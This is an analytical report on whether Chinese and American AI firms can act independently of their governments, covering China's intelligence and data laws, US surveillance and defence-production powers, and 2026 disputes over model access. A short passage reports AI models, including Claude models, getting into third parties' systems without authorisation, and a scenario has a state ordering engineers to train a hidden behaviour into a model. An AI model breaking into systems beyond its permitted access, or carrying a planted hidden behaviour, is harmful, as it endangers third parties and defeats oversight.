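# How Independent Are Chinese and American AI Firms from Their Home States?

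## What does it mean for an AI firm to be independent of its state, and why does it matter?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable AI systems. Some proposals for keeping those systems safe over the long term would have the companies accept limits on what they build and how fast, either alongside governments or before them. Each company would then be a party, meaning an actor that takes on obligations in its own name and answers for breaking them. This works only if a company can keep its commitments even when its government doesn't want it to.

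American AI firms made two very different promises in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on the 12th. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, denouncing efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. On the 29th, the same four companies, along with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump "extracted" from them, in the words of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

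*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord under which each firm should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves.

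Chinese firms have signed promises too. In December 2024, 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and the AI subsidiary of state-owned China Telecom, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the alliance is part of CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. CAICT's president led the launch of an expanded version in July 2025. The official account of that launch, in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), credits China with "actively promoting" the companies' voluntary commitments. A year later, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business and 27 other companies signed a pact issued by an industry association on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet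 firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

Who hosts a signing or drafts the text proves little about whether a firm is independent of its state. A president can host a ceremony for something the firms meant to do anyway, and companies may take a text seriously even though a state institute drafted it. Developers from both countries have signed at least one set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found only one Chinese frontier company on the list, Zhipu. By February 2025, when MLex (2025) looked at the signatories, two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined.

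The American firms in this comparison are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (whose DeepMind division builds Gemini), Meta (which owns Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Five of the Chinese firms are large companies for which AI is one business among several: Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), ByteDance (TikTok), Tencent (the messaging app WeChat), Baidu (search) and Huawei (telecoms equipment and chips). The other four are younger and do little except build models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

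### Security through mutual restraint

The hope that several powers can keep one another in check is much older than AI. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney traces it from the ancient Greek city-states to the nuclear age, and calls this line of thought "republican security theory". "Republican" here refers to republics and to the thinkers who asked how a republic could survive both its neighbours and its own rulers.

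The theory starts from Deudney's claim that people's security depends on whether something restrains violent power. Restraint can fail in two opposite ways. The first is anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the actors. People may live tolerably well under anarchy as long as they cannot do one another much harm. Once they can, anarchy is incompatible with security, and new technology keeps enlarging the area over which people can do such harm. The second is a government strong enough to end the anarchy, which may threaten its subjects as severely as the anarchy did. John Locke, whom Deudney cites, thought a person was worse off under the arbitrary power of one man commanding 100,000 than under that of 100,000 men acting singly.

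Deudney's solution is a structure he calls "negarchy", in which each power can block the others and none commands the whole. Deudney (1995), *The Philadelphian system*, uses the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a worked example. The Union was not a proper state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of separate states. It lasted about seventy years and ended in civil war, which is a reason to doubt that mutual restraint is a permanent fix.

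In a review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) explains that some restraints come from material circumstances and others have to be built. A mountain range is a material restraint. In AI, a shortage of advanced chips might be another, while people have to construct an accord or an inspection scheme. Inoguchi admired the book but had two complaints that also apply to AI. Deudney based the theory on one Western tradition, although similar ideas occur in the political thought of many non-Western countries. He also left it unclear how the world would reach a mutually restraining order without a good deal of violence or domination on the way.

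### Why count companies among the powers?

The parts in Deudney's theory are political communities with weapons. Extending the theory to companies takes a further argument, usually about who makes the decisions. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a few private companies largely decide what frontier AI is built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. States still hold formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. Chesterman argues that companies and states have different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them towards a common end. Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, sees a contest over access to the technology and control of it that now sets governments against the companies as well as against each other. The sums involved are correspondingly large. Anthropic's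 leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reports, and OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

There is also no formal obstacle to a company being party to an agreement. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on how to fit AI into existing balances of power, governments and individuals were negotiating with corporations and holding them to account before the law recognised that corporations could hold assets, make contracts, sue and be sued. But a company that can sign an agreement may not be able to carry it out against its government's wishes. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that AI companies already make geopolitical decisions that people normally leave to states. Such companies can still be instruments of state power, and the paper also draws on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham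 Newman on how states turn corporate infrastructure and supply chains into weapons.

Other proposals leave companies out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states, govern it through an executive council and verify each other's compliance. It keeps the number of parties small to stay flexible. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies took a middle position in July 2026. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

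Independence matters most to those who want companies to be part of a restraint system, an arrangement in which several powerful actors accept limits and can hold one another back. If two governments and ten companies joined such a system, it would appear to have twelve independent parties. But if each government decided what five of the companies did, there would be only two, and the system would be weaker than it looked. This is why people dispute whether firms can be separate parties when those on one side may be arms of their state, meaning firms whose government decides their conduct on the matter in question, whoever owns them.

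People in each country already suspect that the other's AI firms are not independent of the state. In the essay that set off the September calls for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, "CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead, as Berkowitz reports. The phrase assumes that Chinese projects are tied to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Four days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that the American executives' plea and their government's refusal both serve to contain China. On that view, Amodei and the White House disagree only about tactics within a single national policy. Both views are claims about who makes the decisions, and evidence can support or weaken each of them.

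### Five tests

In this report, independence means a firm's practical ability to decide, refuse, disclose and make commitments against the wishes of its home state, the state whose law and government have the most direct power over it. Independence is a matter of degree and varies by subject, since a government may care a great deal about who gets a firm's best model and not at all about its prices. The report uses five tests to divide independence into parts that can be assessed with evidence.

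1. *Who owns and finances the firm?* Shareholdings are the natural place to start, but percentages mislead in both directions. A state with 1% may hold a veto, and a firm with no state shareholder may live on state contracts or loans. Dependence on private investors is a real constraint too, though a different one: it limits what the firm can do without putting the government in charge.

2. *What can the state legally compel?* The things to look for are the orders a government can give, which body gives them, and whether a court can strike them down. Compulsion can run either way. A state might order a firm to hand over a model, or forbid it to release one, and it might also forbid a pause that the firm had promised to others.

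3. *Can the firm refuse and survive?* A right to say no is worth little if the government can then cancel contracts, withhold licences or open investigations until the firm gives in. The best evidence is open conflict, which is scarce. A firm that never quarrels with its government may simply agree with it, or may have learned not to try.

4. *Can the firm disclose an order or a breach?* The other parties can respond only to what they find out. Under the White House accord the outside auditor reports to a committee of the firm's own board, so a rival would depend on the firm to pass on bad news. Amodei's plan goes further. Anthropic committed itself, without waiting for anyone, to giving independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Even so, a secrecy order that covered the evaluators as well would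 leave outsiders no wiser.

5. *Can the firm leave, or find other customers and capital?* Companies do look for permissive jurisdictions, as Chesterman remarks, and a believable threat to go makes refusal cheaper. Software moves easily. Data centres do not, and a government may be able to stop staff, chips or money from crossing the border.

A firm can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an imaginary company, Tarn, has no state shareholders, investors in six countries and customers in forty. Tarn and three foreign rivals promise one another to keep their strongest models away from every military. A year later, the security ministry in Tarn's home country orders it to hand over a copy of its strongest model and makes it a crime to mention the order. No court will hear an appeal, so Tarn complies, and its rivals go on believing that the promise holds. Judged by ownership alone,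 Tarn is fully independent, but it fails the tests of compulsion and disclosure, which are the ones that matter for this promise. If the state instead owned a third of Tarn, but the courts could quash the order and the law let Tarn publish it, Tarn would do worse on ownership but its rivals would have better reason to trust it.

### Independence is not virtue

A firm can pass all five tests and still behave badly. Basu notes that on the day of the White House signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By that account, the executives made the choice themselves. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation, Mascellino writes, and Meta has disclosed a similar testing incident. An independent firm may also promise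 restraint for selfish reasons. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their call would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies already in the lead.

A firm under tight control might behave better than any of these if the government controlling it were cautious, but only for as long as that caution lasted. A system of restraint depends less on its parties' good character than on their ability to act separately, so that one can object or raise the alarm when another goes wrong.

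That ability makes limits on AI harder to enforce, because governments enforce limits on companies by compelling them. A government that can hold a firm to a promise can often use the same power to make the firm break it. Under the states-only draft on superintelligence, Washington and Beijing would each have to assure the other that nobody under its authority was pushing AI past the agreed line. That assurance would be hardest to give about a company that did well on all five tests.

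## What does China's National Intelligence Law require of companies?

People who describe Chinese firms as arms of the state often rely on a single sentence in Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work. According to *Lawfare by proxy*, a post by the Czech China research project Sinopsis, Western warnings about Huawei regularly cite the law, partly because a published statute is easier to point to than the workings of the Chinese political system or classified reports of real incidents. Specialists disagree about how far the duty goes and whether it changed anything.

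### What the articles provide

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) took effect on 28 June 2017. According to Du and Yu (2020), the current version dates from an amendment of 27 April 2018. Much of the law concerns the intelligence agencies themselves, and only about ten of its 32 articles matter to a company.

Under Article 7, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). They must also keep secret any intelligence work they know about. Article 7 does not specify whom they must help, but Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to "demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". Article 5 identifies these agencies as the state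 security organs and the intelligence branches of the police and the military.

Article 16 also lets intelligence officers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take away files and other items, once they have the right approval and papers. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must later return and pay for. Tanner points out that security laws from before 2017 already gave officials similar powers.

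The law's main reassurance for companies is Article 8, which requires intelligence work to proceed "in accordance with the law", respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers from exceeding their powers or disclosing trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. A company could cite these articles to an officer, but none of them suspends a demand while someone decides whether it is lawful.

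The National Intelligence Law penalizes individuals and sets no fine for companies. Under Article 28, if someone obstructs intelligence work, the intelligence agency can recommend that their employer discipline them. Alternatively, state security organs or the police can warn the person or detain them for up to 15 days. Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is a crime. Article 29 applies the same penalties to anyone who leaks state secrets connected with intelligence work.

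The law does not define several important terms, including "intelligence" and "intelligence work". Article 2 ties them to President Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which Tanner reads as broad enough to cover almost any economic, technological or cultural issue. An agency could easily fit a frontier AI model into that concept. The law also does not distinguish between obstructing an agency and merely failing to help it.

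A company that considers a demand improper can report it under Article 27, which gives everyone the right to report abuses, requires the authority that receives a report to investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and bans retaliation. Tanner suspects that companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and found no procedure for staying a demand or filing a lawsuit. American companies, by contrast, have taken their own government to court over intelligence requests.

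### Must companies spy for the state?

*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, gives the harshest reading of the law. It treats Article 7 as an announcement that the Party would compel citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world".

The Counterespionage Law of 2014 was mainly defensive, obliging organisations to prevent and stop spying against China. The 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges them to help with China's own intelligence gathering. Tanner sees this as an attempt to shift their duties from "defense" to "offense".

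Jeremy Daum reads the law more narrowly. He is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and the founder of China Law Translate, a site that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025). In 2024 he argued that the law creates no clear duty to go out and collect intelligence, and that it punishes obstruction rather than a failure to volunteer.

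The law's wording supports Daum's reading over the Cipher Brief's. To "support, assist, and cooperate" means helping with someone else's work, and Article 10 assigns that work to the intelligence agencies. Article 12 lets the agencies set up cooperative relationships with people and organisations and entrust tasks to them, which would seem unnecessary if everyone were already required to spy. The wording does not refute Tanner's claim, however, because a company can help with offensive work without starting any of its own.

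It is unclear whether a company can safely refuse a demand from an intelligence agency. Leaving an agency's letter unanswered is not obviously obstruction. But the state security organs can both make such a demand and detain people for obstructing it. They would be the first to decide what counts as obstruction, and might well be the only ones.

### Which companies does the law cover?

*Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a study by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, examines which companies the law covers. The firm worked from an English translation and the principles of international law, and chose not to examine what the law requires. It concluded that the law covers every company established in China, including the Chinese subsidiary of a foreign group, but not the foreign parent.

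The law could extend to the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent company. China might claim jurisdiction over the whole corporate group. It might also approach Chinese citizens who work at the subsidiary, or tell the parent to give the subsidiary instructions and replace managers who refuse. The law sets no geographical limit on the citizens it binds, so it would technically apply to a Chinese engineer at an American AI company, though an engineer who complied might be breaking local law.

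A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text has only "organizations". Commentators have interpreted this change in opposite ways. Tanner saw it as a softening that officials could get round by approaching a company's staff as individual citizens. Mannheimer Swartling read "organizations" as a deliberate catch-all, as did Carlsson (2025) in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre. The second interpretation fits the ordinary meaning of "organizations" better, and even under the first, a company would gain little from the change.

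Donald Clarke, a George Washington University law professor who has studied the Chinese legal system for more than forty years, thinks formal boundaries matter less than who can pressure whom. Reynolds's *US Legal Expert* quotes his view that the Chinese parent must do what the authorities tell it, and a wholly owned subsidiary must do what the parent tells it. ByteDance is a Cayman Islands company, and Clarke was puzzled about what legal basis China could have for forbidding it to sell TikTok, according to the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*. But the government can still pressure ByteDance because it operates in China.

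### Other laws that reach an AI company

Other statutes deal with a company's data in more detail. Tanner thought the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 could burden companies more than the Intelligence Law, because it gives officials much more specific access to corporate networks, including proprietary code and the business and personal data that firms must store in China. It also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security organs. The amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps that duty and adds an article on AI that supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

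The Data Security Law of 2021 fills part of the gap that Daum identified. Under Article 35, police and state security organs that need data to protect national security or investigate crime must go through "strict" approval procedures, and organisations must then cooperate. Under Article 48, a company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, even if it does not obstruct the agency. The maximum, about $70,000, is too small to matter much to Tencent, so if large firms comply, it is probably for other reasons. Article 36 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an inspectorate set up under an international AI agreement would count as one of these bodies.

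China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, mostly affects what companies can tell outsiders. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warned that the revision widened espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security interests, a phrase the law does not define. Much like Article 8 of the National Intelligence Law, Article 3 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires officials to act lawfully and to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations (Lexis China, 2023). Even so, Carlsson expects the secrecy rules to deter companies from thorough due diligence, because nobody can be sure in advance what an investigation will find. An outside safety evaluator examining a Chinese model would face the same problem.

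A 2024 revision of the law on state secrets added a category of "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it got out. Carlsson thinks this makes the rules even vaguer. Clarke called the change "kind of a nothingburger" because criminal punishment applies to state secrets, which work secrets by definition are not.

### Logs, weights and silence

If a state security officer visits a model developer in Shanghai and asks for some users' chat logs, the officer can cite Article 14 to request the logs, Article 16 to take them, and the Data Security Law's duty to cooperate. The developer can ask to see the necessary approvals and dispute whether every user on the list is relevant to national security, but it has few grounds for refusing altogether. If an overseas subsidiary holds the logs, the officer can tell the parent company to fetch them.

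A month later the officer returns and asks for the weights of a model that the company has not released. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. None of these provisions mentions weights, but the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would seem to include a file of weights. The company might reply that Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, equipment and buildings but does not list intellectual property. It might add that Article 8 protects its lawful interests, and that an unreleased model is surely among the most important of them. Both arguments are reasonable, but it is unclear who would hear them.

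The officer might also want the developer's engineers to train a hidden behaviour into the model. The legal basis for this is weaker, because none of these provisions expressly authorises an order to alter a product. The agency would have to read the general duty to "assist" broadly enough to cover one.

Finally, the officer tells the company to keep all of this secret. The law is clearest on this point. Article 7 requires secrecy, and Article 29 makes anyone who leaks a state secret liable to detention or prosecution. The developer could still complain to the authorities under Article 27, but it could not safely warn a foreign company that was relying on its promise to keep the weights secure.

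### What is known of actual use

There is no public record of a Chinese agency using the National Intelligence Law to obtain logs, weights or anything else from an AI company. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the duty of secrecy would keep any such use hidden.

Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that the government "did not and will not ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries", as quoted by Reynolds. According to Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, Huawei's position was that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work.

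Yet Huawei faced security demands from the Chinese government as early as the 1990s, according to an interview with Eva Dou, who wrote a book on the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (2025). The two accounts may be compatible, because a security demand need not involve spying abroad. Dou also reports that Huawei resisted becoming too intertwined with Beijing because its founder, Ren Zhengfei, feared that the company would lose its competitive edge if the state bureaucracy absorbed it. She adds that technology companies in China, the United States and elsewhere must all cooperate with their governments' national security requirements.

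American action against Chinese companies has rested largely on what China could do. A 2012 congressional investigation of Huawei and the equipment maker ZTE found that breaches of national security were possible but did not conclude that any had occurred. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order from the American telecoms regulator, the FCC, barred the use of certain federal subsidies to buy Huawei equipment. The FCC found the company "highly susceptible" to coercion, and also relied on known security flaws in the equipment and on classified material that outsiders cannot assess. To support its finding that Chinese agencies can demand customer information, it cited the Mannheimer Swartling study, which had expressly left the content of the duty out of its scope.

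The case against TikTok had a similar weakness. A commentator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why TikTok Ban Harms US Interests Home and Abroad* accepted that China could in theory demand huge amounts of data about Americans, but complained that the US government had given the public no compelling evidence that the threat was more than theoretical. In the litigation over the ban, the government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. A government does not need proof of past coercion to guard against future coercion, but the law alone is not enough evidence that Beijing already uses it in this way.

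### Who could stop the state?

The fullest argument over the law's limits also began with Huawei. In May 2018 two lawyers from Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm, submitted a declaration to the FCC supporting Huawei's claim that Chinese authorities could not compel it to install backdoors (hidden ways into its equipment). Their case depends on the words "according to law" in Article 7. If the article requires only lawful help, and no law authorises an order to install a backdoor, a company has no duty to obey such an order. In the Financial Times, Zhong Lun added that the intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the privacy that China's constitution protects.

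Chinese institutions have defended the law along similar lines. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS, 2021) accused the US government of misinterpreting the law through "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions", including the assumption that it could force Chinese companies to build backdoors into products they sell abroad.

Other lawyers were unconvinced. Lester Ross, a partner in the Beijing office of the American firm WilmerHale, told the Financial Times that the argument was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger matter of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, said that Huawei "cannot refuse".

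Sinopsis also challenged the credibility of the lawyers involved. Huawei presented a review by the London firm Clifford Chance as independent support, although the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. One of the two Zhong Lun lawyers was a Party member, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. These facts make the Zhong Lun opinion poor evidence of what would happen to a company that acted on it, but they don't refute the lawyers' reading of the statute, which is fair as far as backdoors are concerned.

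In March 2019, Clarke replied to Zhong Lun that the limits on the party-state are political, not legal. A blog post, *Huawei* (2019), quotes Clarke's remark that the government can bring "a whole variety of pressures" to bear on a company, far beyond criminal prosecution. The FCC order lists control over subsidies, employee unions and outright threats among these pressures. Clarke gives the example of Jack Ma of Alibaba, who disappeared from view for several months after criticising China's financial regulators. Clarke doubts that even China's own law could justify the disappearance. If Clarke is right, the phrase "according to law" gives a company little protection, because the state can bypass the law when it wants something badly enough.

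Huawei commissioned a rebuttal and sent it to the FCC in November 2019. The rebuttal called Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence" and argued that Huawei could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law if the government ordered it to install spyware. To show that this route was real, it cited a public directory of millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from administrative acts. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had also submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

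The directory shows that Chinese courts hear ordinary complaints against officials, but not that they would hear one against an intelligence agency. The same statute also keeps "acts of state" in fields such as defence and diplomacy out of the courts. Harris (2023), a practising lawyer, estimated that Chinese courts abandon fairness in about ten percent of cases, those that bear on Party power and control. Harris thinks judges now see more cases as touching national interests. A dispute over a frontier model would probably be one of these cases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Rule by Law* (2023) likewise credits the Party with making the legal system more efficient and professional, but warns against mistaking this for acceptance of the rule of law.

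American judges have often viewed Chinese courts more favorably. In *The Chinese Legal System in U.S. Courts*, Clarke (2023) examined 76 American cases that raised the matter. In 60 of them, a defendant wanted the case dismissed so that a court in China, or sometimes elsewhere, could hear it instead, and the judges agreed 37% of the time. In one case, an American software firm accused the Chinese government of stealing its intellectual property, and the judge accepted that the firm could get a fair trial against the government in China. DeLisle had testified to that effect, and the judge dismissed Clarke's contrary testimony as "speculative". These rulings are weak evidence against Clarke's view. He read the filings and found that the judges seldom heard from experts on how Chinese courts work and relied on precedents that did not support the point they were cited for.

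Clarke thinks it is broadly right, if a little crude, to say that Chinese judges do as their political superiors tell them. He told Reynolds that the courts "are an arm of the state" and that China openly rejects the separation of powers. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a study by an American research group, concluded that foreign ownership of a company is not a security threat in itself, but that China stands out for its combined legal and extra-legal ability to make companies comply.

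Carlsson similarly concludes that the law confirmed an existing practice and changed little for Chinese citizens, who already found it hard to resist the authorities because the legal system is part of the party-state. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying existing practice, though with significant new principles. Repealing Article 7 would therefore do little for an AI developer, since officials were making security demands of Huawei some twenty years before the article existed. A court that could quash such demands would help far more, even with Article 7 unchanged. The lack of such a court is stronger evidence of the party-state's control over Chinese firms than anything in the law.

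## What can the US government compel an AI firm to do, and what limits it?

Congress has passed statutes that each let certain officials demand a certain kind of help, but the United States has no law as broad as China's Article 7, which requires every organisation to support intelligence work. Some of the US statutes cover the data an AI firm holds about its users. Others might extend to its engineers or models, and in June 2026 the government used one of the latter to make Anthropic switch off its two newest models within hours.

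### Handing over users' data

For eighteen years the government's broadest power over communications companies was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes it as warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad with the "compelled assistance" of US companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification setting out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in secret, can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct companies to help it watch particular people without asking the court to approve each target.

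A company that objects to a directive can challenge it before the FISC, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it on pain of contempt. Yahoo challenged directives in 2007 under a short-lived predecessor of Section 702 and lost twice. The government sought fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo's identity stayed secret for several years. In 2022 another company, whose name is still secret, won when the FISC agreed that the company was not the kind of communications provider the statute covered. An appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Congress responded in 2024 by widening the definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. A company that runs chatbots in data centres would have trouble arguing that it falls outside the new definition.

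Congress then failed to renew Section 702, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing directives stay in force until they expire, the FISC can still enforce them, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. EPIC, an American privacy group, reported that the court had already recertified the surveillance through March 2027. After that, unless Congress revives the power, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican Senate committee chairs have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

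A senior FBI official can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval by certifying that the records sought are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use the letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of any messages. The official can also forbid the company to mention the letter. The company can ask a federal court to set aside either the demand or the gag, as Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, did in 2004. The FBI dropped its demand two years later, but Merrill could not describe it in full until 2015.

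Federal law lets companies publish the number of these secret orders only in broad ranges. A foreign partner of an American AI firm could therefore learn that the firm had received some orders, but not what the orders required.

### Changing the software

The government has tried to use the All Writs Act of 1789 to make a company alter its product. The Act lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. Only a judge can issue such an order, and only in support of a case or warrant already before the court. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system that let the FBI try passcodes without limit.

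Apple publicly refused. It argued that the Act gave courts no such power, and that forcing its engineers to write code would violate its First Amendment right to free speech. The day before the hearing, the government told the court that it might have another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had sided with Apple, partly because Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. The government appealed, but dropped that case too after someone supplied the passcode.

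In the main Supreme Court precedent, from 1977, the justices required a telephone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. They stressed that the burden on the company was small and that the FBI had no other practical way to do the job. An order to train a hidden behaviour into an AI model would be much harder to defend on those grounds, because it would take skilled work and would badly damage the firm if customers found out. But no appeals court has ruled on such an order for either a phone or an AI model.

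The government can more easily win demands for something that already exists. In 2013 the FBI obtained a warrant for the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small email company. The keys would have exposed the traffic of all its users, not only the one target. The owner stalled, a judge imposed fines of $5,000 a day, and the owner then gave up the keys and closed the company. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding, mainly because Lavabit had not raised its objections in time. Model weights resemble those keys because one file gives away everything, though a warrant for weights would still need a link to a crime.

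### Supplying the military

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or officials acting for him, require a company to accept national defence orders it is capable of filling and to put them ahead of other customers' orders. No court has to approve these orders in advance. The Act doesn't automatically bar a company from disclosing them, although classified contracts stay secret. A company can sue, or refuse an order and defend itself if prosecuted. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

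President Joe Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful uses" or face penalties. According to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Hegseth warned that the department might instead invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without restrictions. The department never did, so it remains unclear whether the Act authorizes this.

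Part of the difficulty is that "without restrictions" could mean without contractual limits or without trained refusals. The limits in dispute, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, were contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. Dropping them would have taken no engineering. But developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and removing that training would mean making a different product.

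The government's best argument is that the Act covers services as well as goods and lets the president decide who is able to supply them. A firm would point to Commerce Department rules that let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something it does not supply. A model stripped of its safeguards would seem to be something Anthropic does not supply. It is less clear that limits on use count as terms of sale, and the rules also let Commerce direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The firm therefore has a stronger case against retraining its model than against dropping its limits on use.

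The same reasoning applies to a firm that had promised its rivals to stop training stronger models. The Act might make the firm sell the government more of what it already offers, but nothing in the Act plainly lets officials order a company to develop a new system. If the government did force the firm to break its promise, the rivals could probably not recover their losses in an American court, because the Act shields companies from damages for anything they do to comply with an order.

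### Withholding a model

In 2026, the US government used powers to stop a release more than powers to demand one. Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which outsiders could try their most capable cybersecurity models through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models whose hacking ability passes a threshold, which the director of the National Security Agency determines with classified tests. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. Under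 section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic alone, in a letter the company received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

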